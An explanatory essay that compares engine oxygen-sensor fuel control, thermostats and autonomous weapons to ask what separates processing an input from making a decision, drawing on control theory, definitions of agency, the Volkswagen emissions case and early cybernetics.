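# Processing inputs versus making decisions: engine control, military targeting and the question of agency

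## What is the difference between processing an input and making a decision?

An engine control unit is the computer that sets how much fuel a car's engine receives. An autonomous weapon, once a person has activated it, selects and strikes targets without further human action. Both machines take readings from sensors, apply a rule to them and act on the result. Hardly anyone would say that the engine computer decides to add fuel, but it is less clear whether the weapon decides to fire. States have discussed autonomy in weapons under a United Nations convention since 2014, and the word "decision" appears throughout the debate. Philosophers, computer scientists, engineers and lawyers have drawn the line between processing an input and making a decision in different places.

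### The two machines

A sensor in the car's exhaust responds to leftover oxygen. When the sensor indicates that the engine had more air than its fuel needed (a lean mixture), the computer adds fuel. When it indicates too little air (a rich mixture), the computer cuts the fuel back. The loop repeats many times a minute while the engine runs.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, describes how an autonomous weapon works in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), and many states share its description. The weapon's sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed, weight or a radar echo. If the measurements fit a "target profile", a generalised pattern that represents a type of target, the weapon applies force. This process does not require artificial intelligence, and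 the ICRC counts mines as crude examples of autonomous weapons.

A mine's whole mechanism is visible. It follows a sequence that the British organisation Article 36 calls "sensor-analysis-force". The organisation's *Target profiles* (2019) defines the profile as the set of conditions under which a system will apply force. In a common anti-personnel mine, a spring does the analysis by giving way when something heavier than about 10 kg presses on it. An anti-vehicle mine may need 150 kg. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun in service since 1980, is more elaborate. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes how it searches, detects, evaluates threats, tracks, fires and checks for a kill, with no operator input during the engagement.

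### Neither decides, or both do

One view is that neither the engine computer nor the mine decides anything. People wrote the engine computer's rule, and the sensor only supplies the missing number. The mine also follows a rule, set by the stiffness of a spring. Replacing the spring with a radar and a processor makes the rule longer and the matches more accurate, but the weapon is still following a rule. People chose the target profile, the place and the moment of activation. On this view, if the weapon kills the wrong person, a designer or commander chose badly, and calling the result the machine's "decision" helps that person avoid blame.

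The opposing view is that the weapon decides, because the commander leaves before anyone knows which vehicle, if any, will come down the road. When the weapon later destroys one, something other than a person has settled that it would be that vehicle at that minute. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots draws this conclusion from the ICRC's own definition, arguing in *Targeting people and digital dehumanisation* (2023) that sensor processing, not a human, determines the object, time and place of the attack. The ICRC's explainer *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* says that "the vehicle or the victim" triggers the strike, not the user. Since "decide" ordinarily means to settle a matter, the engine computer must also decide, thousands of times on a long drive. Nobody minds leaving those decisions to a machine, but people do mind when the decision is to kill. Sharkey (2018),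 writing as chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems aka "killer robots"*, holds that delegating that decision to a machine "crosses a fundamental moral line".

Both views imply more than their supporters want. If following a fixed rule from input to output rules out deciding, it is hard to see how a human brain could decide anything, since neurons obey physical law as strictly as springs do. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (Biehl, 2018) describes a more general puzzle. An agent is supposed to make things happen, but if the laws of physics determine everything that happens, there seems to be nothing left for the agent to do. Biehl does not conclude that there are no agents. He notes that regions of space with humans in them are usually far more dangerous than regions without, and that nobody has fully explained how such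 a difference arises among regions that obey the same laws. The other view has the opposite problem, because if settling an outcome with no person present counts as deciding, then a mousetrap decides. A useful distinction has to include the brain and exclude the mousetrap.

### What a thermostat does

A room thermostat shows the basic concepts of control. *Intelligent Agents, Multi-Agent Systems, & Cybernetics* (2024), a slide deck from the design consultancy Dubberly Design Office, labels the parts. Someone sets the dial to 68°F, which is the set-point, or wanted value. A thermometer is the sensor, the furnace is the actuator (the part that acts on the room), and cold weather outside is a disturbance. A comparator between the sensor and the actuator checks the measured temperature against the set-point and switches the furnace on or off. Engineers call the part that works out the action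 the controller, and in a simple thermostat the comparator is the whole controller.

The controller carries out an input-output mapping, a rule that fixes the output for each input or each history of inputs. Many thermostats, for example, switch the furnace on at one temperature, say 67°F, and off at a higher one, say 69°F, so that it doesn't keep turning on and off. At 68°F, whether the furnace is running depends on which of those two temperatures the room reached last. So a device can have a kind of memory and still only carry out a mapping.

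A furnace warms a room, the room warms a thermometer, and the thermometer's reading switches the furnace on or off. This is an example of feedback, which FBSwiki's *Introduction*, on the companion site to a textbook on feedback systems, defines as two or more changing systems connected so that each influences the other. The system is closed loop while this circle of influence is complete, and open loop if it is broken at any point. A heater on a timer is open loop because it comes on at six whatever the room's temperature. A control textbook from Pearson distinguishes the two by whether the controller uses a measurement of the output it is controlling.

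Better controllers do more than switch on and off. One of the commonest is the PID controller, whose name abbreviates proportional, integral and derivative. Write *e* for the error, the set-point minus the measured value. The controller's output is then

$$u = k_p e + k_i \int e\,dt + k_d \frac{de}{dt}$$

where the three constants *k* are weights that an engineer tunes. The first term pushes back in proportion to the present error. The second adds up past error and keeps pushing until none is left. The third responds to how fast the error is changing, and so anticipates where it is heading. That last term can look like foresight. But the formula still only turns a history of readings into a setting for the furnace, and nowhere does it lay two courses of action side by side.

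A machine can have a sensor without having feedback. A mine's spring responds to the weight of whatever steps on it, but the mine is open loop because nothing measures what the explosion did. Phalanx does measure its result, by checking for a kill, and an engine computer does so continuously. By the standards of control engineering, the family car is therefore more sophisticated than the mine. Anyone who says that the mine makes a decision but the engine computer doesn't must be relying on something other than feedback.

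A machine is autonomous if it operates without a person's intervention for some stated task and period, as a thermostat does overnight. An autonomous machine need not be intelligent, and the term means little unless the task is specified. For example, the ICRC does not count a missile as an autonomous weapon merely because it navigates by itself, since a person may still have picked its target. An agent is a system that acts in pursuit of goals. People disagree about whether a thermostat pursues a temperature of 68°F or merely reaches it, but the philosopher Daniel Dennett was prepared to count it as a minimal case of a system with beliefs and desires.

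### Three senses of "decide"

In the weak sense, a decision is an output that depends on a condition, as when a program chooses between two branches. A thermostat decides in this sense whenever it switches the furnace on or off, and engineers use the word this way. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook on artificial intelligence includes diagrams of an agent's "decision process". Dubberly Design Office maps those diagrams onto the thermostat loop and places the decision process inside the comparator.

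In the strong sense, to decide is to pick one of several represented options after comparing their expected results. Russell and Norvig's example of a self-driving taxi, which the same slides retell, shows where the two senses part. The car in front brakes, so the taxi brakes: a condition-action rule covers it, and the decision is a weak one. At a junction the taxi could turn left, turn right or go straight on, and nothing about the junction fixes the answer, which depends on where the passenger is going. Several routes may lead there, some quicker or safer than others. What Russell and Norvig call a utility-based agent uses a model of the world to predict what each action *a* would lead to, scores each possible resulting state *s* with a utility *U*, and takes the action with the highest expected utility:

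$$EU(a) = \sum_s P(s \mid a)\,U(s)$$

Here *P*(*s* | *a*) is the probability of the state given the action. An ordinary thermostat doesn't decide in this sense, because it has no internal representations of "heat now" and "wait an hour", no forecast of the temperature and the gas bill under each, and no way of ranking the forecasts.

In the institutional sense, which has little to do with mechanism, a decision is the step that commits an organisation to an outcome for which someone must answer. Suppose the manager of a care home sets the thermostat to 55°F in January to save money, and a resident falls ill. The thermostat's comparator kept the furnace off, but the manager made the decision, and an inquiry would focus on the manager. The law of armed conflict uses the word in roughly this way. Brehm (2019) explains in *Targeting people* that attackers must do everything feasible to verify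 that the law does not protect their targets, and must be able to suspend or cancel an attack that would cause disproportionate civilian harm. These duties fall on people with authority over an attack, whatever equipment they use.

Once the senses of "decision" are separated, the two opposed arguments contradict each other less directly. People who hold that neither machine decides are usually denying a decision in the strong sense. They have a good case for a spring, or for any weapon that only matches readings against a profile. If they then conclude that the commander decided, they are making a claim in the institutional sense, and it does not follow, because the absence of deliberation inside a machine is no evidence that a person deliberated about the particular target.

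The ICRC position paper says that a human always makes the decision to launch the weapon and carry out the attack. It also says that users of such weapons do not choose, and probably will not know, which person or object will trigger a strike. Both statements can be true, because a commander may have decided to attack without anyone deciding that a particular truck would be hit.

Campaigners move in the reverse direction, from the weak sense of "decision" to the institutional one. They point out that sensor and software settle the outcome, which shows a decision in the weak sense, but they are alarmed about decisions in the institutional sense. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control declared in its founding statement, quoted in FindLaw's legal commentary *When machines kill*, that "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people". In the weak sense, every anti-personnel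 mine already makes that decision, and the principle would forbid all weapons that sensors trigger against people, which some campaigners would welcome. In the strong sense, it would allow mines and forbid only weapons that weigh alternatives. In the institutional sense, it is hard to know what the principle would forbid, because a machine cannot answer for anything. Campaigners presumably fear that people will let the machine's output replace a decision they should make themselves. *When machines kill* also raises the question of what it means for a machine to "decide" to kill.

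The dispute is only partly about words. It also involves the factual question of whether a given weapon's software compares options, and the legal and moral question of whether a commander who activates a weapon over ten square kilometres for six hours has decided enough to satisfy the law. Choosing words more carefully will not answer the legal and moral question.

### "Agent" is no firmer

A tempting way round the difficulty is to ask whether the machine is an agent, on the assumption that agents decide and devices do not. But the word "agent" has the same problem. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, the survey that many later definitions start from, separated two usages in computing. Their weak notion requires four properties:

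- autonomy, which for them means operating without direct human intervention and having some control over one's own actions and internal state;
- social ability, meaning interaction with other agents through some kind of language;
- reactivity, meaning a timely response to changes in the surroundings;
- pro-activeness, meaning goal-directed behaviour that takes the initiative and does not only respond.

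The stronger notion of agency also requires that people think of the system, or build it, using concepts they usually apply to humans, such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation.

A thermostat reacts to its surroundings and runs unattended. It has no social ability, and whether it is pro-active depends on whether holding a set-point counts as having a goal. A solitary loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until something matches its target profile, would also lack social ability, but that seems irrelevant if the concern is whom it might hit. Wooldridge and Jennings were listing what software researchers meant by "agent" and had no reason to consider munitions.

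Wooldridge and Jennings (1994), in *Agent Theories, Architectures, and Languages*, observed that one can consistently describe a transistor as an agent if agency requires only autonomous rational action. A stricter condition, which they took from Yoav Shoham, requires symbolic representation and something like reasoning. This excludes transistors and thermostats, but also Rodney Brooks's robots, which performed impressive tasks without either. Wooldridge and Jennings instead proposed calling something an agent when the simplest consistent way to describe it is in terms of beliefs and desires. One can describe a light switch as a cooperative agent that passes current when it believes we want it to, but this adds nothing because we already understand the switch. Awkwardly, the same machine might count as an agent by this definition for a puzzled user but not for the engineer who designed it.

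Researchers warned in 1995 that "agent" could become a "noise" term. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, argues that this has happened and that language models made it worse. Bent collects rival definitions from industry, including the software company LangChain's, which describes an agent as a system that uses a language model "to decide the control flow of an application". This definition relies on the idea of deciding to explain agency, so it can't help explain what deciding is.

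Bent's remedy is a set of minimum requirements for agency. An agent must have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment, pursue goals through planning in several steps, and keep an updated picture of its surroundings that persists between interactions. Its goals must also adapt to circumstances. Simple input-output mappings and purely reactive systems fail these requirements, which seem to exclude an ordinary thermostat. It is not obvious where a thermostat with a little memory would fall, because Bent treats a standard robot vacuum cleaner as an agent of a modest grade, and illustrates the lowest grade of coherence over time with a smart home system that holds temperature settings and remembers recent preferences. Biehl takes agents to be things that perceive, act and pursue goals, but his thesis leaves goal pursuit undefined, which suggests that it is hard to define.

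The definitions do not answer the main questions. Does a loop that corrects an error have a goal, or only a set-point? Could an observer tell an agent from a device by behaviour alone, and if not, what would the observer need to find inside? When does matching a profile count as selecting a target? If a person approves a machine's recommendation, who has made the decision? It is also unclear how much a machine's danger depends on the answers, since a mine can kill whether or not anyone calls it an agent. The engine is the easier machine to start with because nobody disputes how it works.

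## How does an engine regulate its fuel and air?

A petrol engine can run on a mixture somewhat richer or leaner than the chemically balanced one. The computer is programmed to keep the mixture balanced because of the catalytic converter, a ceramic honeycomb in the exhaust whose thin coating of precious metal turns pollutants into less harmful gases. The mixture's lambda is its actual air-fuel ratio divided by the ratio at which fuel and oxygen are both completely used up. A lambda of 1 is balanced, a higher value is lean and a lower one is rich. According to the textbook chapter *Reciprocating internal combustion engines*, an engine is most efficient at a lambda of about 1.2, so holding it at 1 uses a little more fuel to make the exhaust cleaner.

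### Why the mixture has to balance

The converter has to deal with three pollutants at once. Carbon monoxide and unburnt hydrocarbons come from fuel that didn't finish burning, and they need oxygen. Nitrogen oxides, which form when the heat of combustion makes nitrogen and oxygen from the air combine, need to lose oxygen. In balanced exhaust each side supplies what the other lacks, for example when carbon monoxide takes the oxygen out of nitric oxide:

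$$2\,\mathrm{CO} + 2\,\mathrm{NO} \rightarrow 2\,\mathrm{CO_2} + \mathrm{N_2}$$

When the mixture is lean, free oxygen remains in the exhaust. The carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons react with it instead of with the nitrogen oxides, which leave the tailpipe untreated. When the mixture is rich, the nitrogen oxides lose their oxygen readily, but there isn't enough of it to finish burning the carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons.

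For petrol, the balanced ratio is about 14.7 kg of air to 1 kg of fuel. Octane (C₈H₁₈), one of petrol's components, gives a rough check. One molecule of octane needs 12.5 molecules of oxygen, or 400 parts of oxygen to 114 of fuel by mass. Air is about 23% oxygen by mass, so 114 parts of octane need roughly 1,720 parts of air, a ratio of 15.1. Petrol's ratio is lower because it also contains compounds with less hydrogen, which need less oxygen.

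The converter tolerates very little departure from this ratio. *Reciprocating internal combustion engines* gives a window between lambda 0.99 and 1.00 for converting 90% of the pollutants. Conversion falls to 65% at 0.98 or 1.01, and to 40% at 0.97 or 1.02. NPTEL's *Emission Control for SI Engines*, an Indian university lecture, uses a lower threshold of 80% conversion and gives a window about 0.12 units of air-fuel ratio wide. NAEI, the UK's national inventory of air pollution, gives a tolerance of 0.05 either side of 14.6. The figures differ slightly, but all three windows are about 1% wide or less. In *Three-way catalysts (TWC)*, the manufacturer Johnson Matthey claims reductions of over 99% if the ratio stays accurate.

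A fixed table of fuel quantities would not keep the mixture inside such a window for long, because injectors wear, fuel varies and air-flow meters drift. Andersson and Eriksson, in *Three Way Catalyst Control using PI-style Controller with HEGO Sensor Feedback*, explain that feedback is needed because some disturbances cannot be measured and any model of the engine has errors. The computer therefore needs a measurement of the result.

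### A sensor with two readings

The usual sensor contains a piece of zirconia, a ceramic that conducts oxygen ions when it is hot. One face touches the exhaust and the other touches outside air, with a porous layer of platinum on each face as an electrode. Oxygen tends to move from the side where it is plentiful to the side where it is scarce. The ions carry charge, so this tendency produces a voltage:

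$$E = \frac{RT}{4F}\,\ln\frac{p_\text{air}}{p_\text{exhaust}}$$

Here *R* is the gas constant, *T* the absolute temperature, *F* the Faraday constant (the charge on a mole of electrons), and the two *p*'s are the oxygen pressures on the two faces. At 700 °C the factor in front of the logarithm is about 0.021 volts. Lean exhaust might contain 1% oxygen, compared with 21% in the air. The logarithm of 21 is about 3, so the formula gives about 0.06 volts. In rich exhaust the platinum helps the remaining oxygen react with carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons, and the oxygen pressure at the electrode falls to about 10⁻¹⁹ atmospheres. The logarithm is then about 42, and the voltage is nearly 0.9 volts.

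A real sensor typically produces 0.1 to 0.2 volts when the mixture is lean and 0.8 to 0.9 volts when it is rich. The voltage changes sharply between these ranges because the oxygen pressure falls by many powers of ten as the mixture crosses lambda 1. The computer treats any voltage below about 0.45 as lean and any voltage above it as rich.

The sensor therefore shows whether the mixture has too much fuel or too little, but almost nothing about how far it is from balance. Wide-range sensors measure that distance too. *Developing a Period-Based Air-Fuel Ratio Controller Using a Low-Cost Switching Sensor* (Maloney, 2014) reports that engineers often used wide-range sensors in development but that manufacturers generally thought them too expensive for mass production. The diagnostic rules in the California Code of Regulations now cover both types. The switching sensor is the better example here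 because a control loop built on it shows how much a machine can do with one bit of information.

### The loop, step by step

The computer starts from the air. It measures or estimates how much is entering the engine and works out how much fuel would balance it. Under Californian law the factory's programmed quantities are the "base fuel schedule", before any correction that the car has learned. The service instructions in Saab WIS Online's *DTC P0171 or P0172* expect an idling engine to draw between 2 and 6 grams of air a second. At 4 grams, the base quantity is 4 ÷ 14.7, or 0.27 grams of fuel a second. The computer turns this into a length of time for which each injector stays open. It then multiplies by a correction *c* that depends on the oxygen sensor:

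$$\text{fuel} = \frac{\text{air}}{14.7}\,(1 + c)$$

If every injector is partly clogged and delivers 5% less fuel than the computer commands, the engine receives 0.95 of the fuel it needs. Lambda therefore starts at 1 ÷ 0.95, or 1.053, and the sensor's voltage is low. Commanding 1 ÷ 0.95 times as much fuel, a correction of +5.26%, would fix the shortfall exactly. The computer cannot calculate this correction, because the voltage would be low whether the shortfall was 5% or 15%, so it adds 0.5% and checks the voltage again.

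| Step | Correction | Fuel delivered, as a share of what the air needs | Lambda | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.950 | 1.053 | lean |
| 1 | +0.5% | 0.955 | 1.047 | lean |
| 5 | +2.5% | 0.974 | 1.027 | lean |
| 10 | +5.0% | 0.998 | 1.003 | lean |
| 11 | +5.5% | 1.002 | 0.998 | rich |

The reading flips at the eleventh step. The computer now takes 0.5% away, the reading turns lean again, and the correction goes on alternating between 5.0% and 5.5%. The whole rule fits into a few lines:

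```
repeat:
    if sensor_voltage < 0.45:            # lean
        correction = correction + 0.005
    else:                                # rich
        correction = correction - 0.005
    keep correction between -0.25 and +0.25
    inject (measured_air / 14.7) * (1 + correction)
```

The 25% limit is illustrative, and manufacturers set their own. The "if" makes this a decision in the weak sense, but the program, like the thermostat, doesn't compare options.

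The table leaves out one complication. The sensor sits downstream, so it responds to a mixture that the computer ordered some time ago. Andersson and Eriksson estimate this transport delay as the time the engine takes for one intake, one compression and one expansion stroke. Together these take one and a half turns of the crankshaft, so at *N* revolutions a second the delay is

$$\tau \approx \frac{3}{2N}$$

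That comes to about 110 milliseconds at 800 revolutions a minute and 15 milliseconds at 6,000.

A delay makes the loop overshoot. If the reading in the example lags by two steps, the correction has reached 6.5% when the first rich reading takes effect. It then falls to 4.0% before the first lean reading reverses it. It keeps cycling between those two values, taking ten steps for each round trip, and lambda swings between about 0.988 and 1.012. The correction averages 5.25% over a full cycle, almost exactly what the faulty injector requires. This swing in lambda is realistic, since Andersson and Eriksson measured one of around 1% on an idling engine.

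Engineers call this steady oscillation a limit cycle. With gradual correction alone, as in the pseudocode, a full cycle lasts about four transport delays. The mixture drifts past balance for one delay before the sensor responds, takes another to come back, and then does the same on the other side. Andersson and Eriksson shorten the cycle by adding a proportional term, the first term in the PID formula for controllers. When the reading flips, the controller immediately jumps the mixture back to balance and only then starts drifting the other way. If *A* is the largest swing that the engineer will accept, the settings are

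$$K_I = \frac{A}{\tau}, \qquad K_p = \frac{K_I\,\tau}{2}$$

where *K*<sub>I</sub> sets how fast the mixture drifts and *K*<sub>p</sub> sets the jump. The cycle then lasts two delays instead of four. For a 2% swing at idle, *K*<sub>I</sub> is about 0.18 per second and *K*<sub>p</sub> is 0.01. The jump works only if it suits the delay, and the delay changes with speed and load. The patent *Closed loop fuel control system for an internal combustion engine* explains that a fixed jump will fall short of balance at long delays and go past it at short ones.

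Real engines cycle more slowly than these formulas suggest. Maloney gives typical frequencies of 0.25 to 1 cycles per second. Andersson and Eriksson leave out the sensor's lag and the behaviour of fuel on its way into the cylinder. Engineers also don't always want the fastest cycle.

A moderate oscillation is useful. Maloney cites tests in which swinging the mixture around balance, at a suitable frequency and amplitude, widened the window in which the converter works well. The converter stores oxygen from lean exhaust and from nitrogen oxides, and later uses it to oxidise carbon monoxide. Andersson and Eriksson put the time to fill or empty this store at roughly 3 to 15 seconds, so a swing that reverses within a second or two does little harm. Because the store smooths out these swings, the average mixture matters most, and a swing wider than the window doesn't ruin the exhaust. But too large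 a swing makes the engine's torque fluctuate, and manufacturers normally keep it below 3%.

The oscillation can also make up for the sensor's crudeness. Maloney and his colleagues had the computer vary the fuel in a regular sine wave and time how long the sensor read lean and how long it read rich in each cycle. The two times are equal if the wave centres on the balanced ratio. If the air-fuel ratio instead swings by 0.5 either way around a centre that is 0.25 too lean, it stays above the balanced ratio for two thirds of each cycle. In a two-second cycle, the sensor then reads lean for 1.33 seconds and rich for 0.67. From those times the computer can calculate how lean the mixture is, within a narrow range, even though the sensor only switches between lean and rich. This is inference in a sense, but the computer is applying a formula that Maloney's team wrote in advance, and it uses the result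 to make the same kind of correction as before.

### Rules that look like choices

An engine computer also does things that seem closer to judgement than adding 0.5% at a time, such as sometimes running the engine without using its sensor's signal. A zirconia sensor gives a reliable signal only above about 350 °C, according to *Reciprocating internal combustion engines*, so after a cold start the computer works in open loop, calculating the fuel from stored values and its other sensors. Many sensors now contain a heater to shorten the wait. Many engines also run rich at full throttle, without using the sensor's signal, because the extra fuel helps protect the engine from damage.

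Engineers decide years in advance when a car's sensor readings are good enough to use, and they program that judgement as a condition, such as a minimum temperature for starting closed-loop control. A person who distrusted a thermometer until it had warmed up would be making that kind of judgement themselves. The California Code of Regulations also requires the car to register a fault if the fuel system does not enter closed loop within a set time, and a state official must approve that time limit.

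The computer also learns. In the worked example, the loop would have to climb to 5.26% afresh after every cold start if the correction began at zero each time. To avoid this, the computer keeps two corrections. Short-term fuel trim is the fast-moving one that the oxygen sensor drives, and long-term fuel trim changes much more gradually. If the short-term trim stays positive on average, the computer moves part of it into the long-term trim. Suppose that at each update it moves a tenth of the average. Treating the two trims as if they simply add up, the long-term trim after *n* updates is

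$$L_n = 5.26\%\times(1 - 0.9^n)$$

which gives 3.4% after ten updates and 5.0% after thirty, while the short-term trim sinks back towards zero. The computer can store the result in memory that survives switching the engine off, though disconnecting the battery may erase it.

The car now starts with nearly the right amount of fuel, and two cars of the same model will respond differently to the same reading if one has a clogged injector. This can fairly be called learning, but it is still an input-output mapping, with a longer memory than the thermostat's. The car has learned a number, not that an injector is clogged, and a leaking air hose could produce the same +5%.

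The computer can compare the first oxygen sensor's readings with those of a second sensor behind the converter. While the converter is storing and releasing oxygen properly, the exhaust behind it varies much less than the exhaust in front. If the rear voltage starts to swing like the front sensor's, the converter has probably lost its ability to store oxygen. Andersson and Eriksson also describe using the rear sensor for control. An outer loop adjusts the set-point of the inner loop to hold the rear voltage at 0.6 volts, a sign that the converter is working under the best conditions.

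Engineers chose the 0.6-volt target that the outer loop uses to adjust the inner loop's set-point, so the machine is not choosing what to aim for. The inner loop also has trouble holding the set-point it is given, because a switching sensor can locate balance but not a point slightly to one side of it. When Andersson and Eriksson fed a different set-point into the standard controller, the average mixture hardly moved and the swing grew beyond the 2% they wanted to allow. It worked much better to have the controller hold the fuel steady for a moment after the reading flips, waiting longer on the lean side than on the rich side if the average should be lean. This moved the average by almost the full size of the swing.

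Finally, the computer diagnoses faults. The California Air Resources Board requires manufacturers to monitor virtually every component whose failure could raise emissions and to light a warning lamp when one fails. For most fuel faults, the computer stores a "pending" code when it first detects the fault. It lights the lamp only if the fault appears again on the next drive, or on the next drive under similar conditions. Conditions are similar if the engine speed is within 375 revolutions a minute of the original, the load is within 20% and the state of warm-up is the same. The computer may turn the lamp off after three drives in a row under similar conditions without a fault. If similar conditions don't recur for 80 drives, it may erase the pending code.

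That is a sensible way to avoid false alarms, and a careful mechanic might do much the same. The people who wrote the regulation took that care, and the computer counts drives and compares numbers. In freer language, the regulation refers to a control unit that "makes or processes pass or fail decisions", and its definitions for hybrid cars mention "the intent of the vehicle control system". Engineers and lawyers use these words for convenience, and no reader would conclude that California thinks cars have minds. Whether a loop that corrects errors has a goal is still a real question.

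### When the sensor is wrong

Suppose a damaged wire holds the sensor's signal near 0.1 volts in an otherwise sound engine. The mixture is balanced, but the computer receives a lean reading and adds 0.5% more fuel. Every later reading is also lean, so the computer keeps adding fuel. After fifty steps the correction reaches its limit of 25% and lambda has dropped to 0.80. Large amounts of carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel pass through the converter. The engine keeps injecting 25% too much fuel until a diagnostic rule stops this or somebody repairs the wire.

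ALLDATA, a publisher of repair information, describes a real case that fits this pattern. A 2007 Hyundai Elantra with 122,060 miles on it came into a workshop with its warning lamp on. It had stored codes for a lean mixture, for fuel trim, and for a front oxygen sensor "stuck lean". The long-term trim was +49%, yet the rear sensor constantly read rich, at 900 millivolts. The technician found no exhaust leaks, then unplugged a vacuum hose, which let extra air into the engine. The rear voltage fell to nearly 100 millivolts, while the trim stayed high.

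The hose test was an experiment to check whether the rear sensor was working. A faulty sensor would probably not have responded to the added air. Because this one did, the technician had good reason to believe that the engine had been running rich, and to suspect the front sensor or its wiring. The car's computer kept adding fuel even though it had the same two contradictory readings and had stored a code identifying the front sensor.

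Engine computers can do some cross-checking. The California Code of Regulations uses the term "rationality fault diagnostic" for comparing a sensor's signal with other available information. The Saab instructions mention "intrusive" tests of the converter and the rear sensor, in which the computer deliberately disturbs the system to see how it responds. An engineer could also program the computer to switch to the rear sensor when the front one sticks. But somebody would have to think of each of these conditions in advance. The correction loop itself can change only one quantity, in one direction for each reading, up to a limit. Unlike a controller that predicts the results of several actions and picks the best, it has no other way to reach its set-point when that adjustment fails, so it enriches the mixture until it reaches the limit.

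A car can easily detect when the adaptive correction has used up all the adjustment that the manufacturer allows, and the Californian rule requires it to register a fault when this happens. Other limits apply sooner. Saab treats a trim within 10% either way as normal, and sets a fault code when the average long-term trim has been beyond a stored threshold for about three minutes. The manual in ManualsLib's *Engine General Information and Diagnosis* gives a threshold of 30% for the short-term and long-term trims together, and the fault has to appear on two drives.

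A small exhaust leak can increase emissions without reaching any of these limits. According to the service text in The Chicago Garage's *DTC P0171 Fuel Trim System Lean*, a leak may pull outside air into the exhaust and past the sensor, making the engine appear to run lean. Suppose a crack beside the sensor lets in enough air at its tip to make a balanced mixture look like a lambda of 1.03, while the rest of the exhaust hardly changes. The loop adds about 3% more fuel and the reading begins to alternate between lean and rich, as it should, so nothing the loop measures shows a fault. But the actual lambda is about 0.97, where the converter removes only some 40% of the pollutants, and a 3% trim is well within Saab's normal range. The loop regulates the sensor reading, so it keeps the exhaust clean only while that reading reflects the actual mixture.

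Mechanics find such leaks without using the loop. General Motors' *SES Light with Fuel Trim and or Oxygen Sensor Codes* (2018) recommends blowing smoke or air into the tailpipe and spraying soapy water around the seals and joints, which works well for finding small leaks around the oxygen sensor's mounting.

### Volkswagen's test detector

Unlike a leak, which misleads the engine's computer by accident, Volkswagen's diesel software was designed to mislead regulators. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* describes how software in certain Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche diesels detected when a car was undergoing an emissions test and turned on the full emissions controls only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the permitted level. Tests are fairly easy to recognise because they follow a published schedule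 of speeds, and a car on rollers can cover several miles without anyone turning the steering wheel.

These cars used a different method from the one described above to clean their exhaust. A diesel engine normally runs lean, so its exhaust contains too much free oxygen for a three-way converter to remove the nitrogen oxides. Diesel cars instead use separate devices for different pollutants. California's rules for diesels cover soot filters, and treat the catalyst that removes hydrocarbons separately from the one that removes nitrogen oxides. Some nitrogen-oxide catalysts work only if a reductant, a substance that takes up the oxygen, is injected. Volkswagen's software made diesel controls of this kind less effective, and did not involve the petrol engine's oxygen-sensor loop.

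In outline, the software checked whether a set of readings matched the pattern of a test and ran the engine one way if they did and another way if they didn't. A petrol car switches between open and closed loop by the same logic, though the chemistry differs. The California Code of Regulations allows approved devices that make emissions controls less effective under conditions a driver could reasonably expect to meet, if the manufacturer can justify this as protecting the vehicle against damage or accident. An engineer who saw only the branch in the code, and didn't know what the two modes were for, might not be able to tell a permitted device from a forbidden one.

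The law distinguishes them by what people intended. EPA's *Laws and Regulations related to Volkswagen Violations* explains that the Clean Air Act prohibits making, selling or installing a device that intentionally circumvents emission standards. The intention must be a person's, and the software's inner workings matter mainly as evidence of it.

On 18 September 2015, EPA issued a notice of violation to Volkswagen AG, Audi AG and Volkswagen Group of America. According to CARB's announcement, *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, the notice covered four-cylinder diesels from model years 2009 to 2015. EPA alleged that Volkswagen had broken two provisions of the Clean Air Act by making and selling the cars, according to Biodiesel Magazine's *US EPA busts VW on diesel emissions cheat device*. Center for Auto Safety's *Volkswagen Emissions Defeat Devices Violate EPA Emissions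 Rules* reports that the United States filed a complaint against Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche in January 2016, and that the Federal Trade Commission proposed a court order against Volkswagen that June.

Volkswagen pleaded guilty in a federal court in Detroit in 2017, and later that year judges there sentenced two of its employees, the engineer James Liang and the manager Oliver Schmidt, to prison. The software had determined whether an engine would run clean or dirty thousands of times a day, in cars all over the country, with no person involved at that moment. The decision was still Volkswagen's in the institutional sense, because people at the company had chosen what the software would do when it detected a test.

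## Does correcting an error amount to having a goal?

In 1943 the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow proposed that a machine has a purpose if it corrects its own errors, as the oxygen-sensor loop does. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the idea grew partly out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device that would use tracking data to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it.

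### Purpose as negative feedback

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) wanted to classify an object's behaviour without looking inside the object. They count any change in an object relative to its surroundings as behaviour. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy and passive if the energy comes from outside, as with a thrown stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if one can interpret it as directed to a goal, a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with something else.

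"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" admits that its definition of purpose is vague and makes it more precise by requiring negative feedback. Signals from the goal have to reach the object at some time, and in negative feedback they hold back any output that would overshoot. A clock has no purpose of its own, although somebody made it for one, because its hands are not moving towards any final condition. A gun has none either, since someone can fire it at random. But a torpedo that seeks its target is "intrinsically purposeful".

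By this standard, a car's fuel system has no purpose just after a cold start, when the computer runs in open loop, and acquires one when the sensor is hot enough to use and the loop closes. Mines are harder to classify. Rosenblueth and colleagues allow for purposeful behaviour with no correction along the way, such as a snake striking at a frog too quickly for its eyes to guide the movement. The snake receives a signal from the frog before it strikes, much as a mine receives one from the foot that presses on it, but the mine doesn't aim as the snake does.

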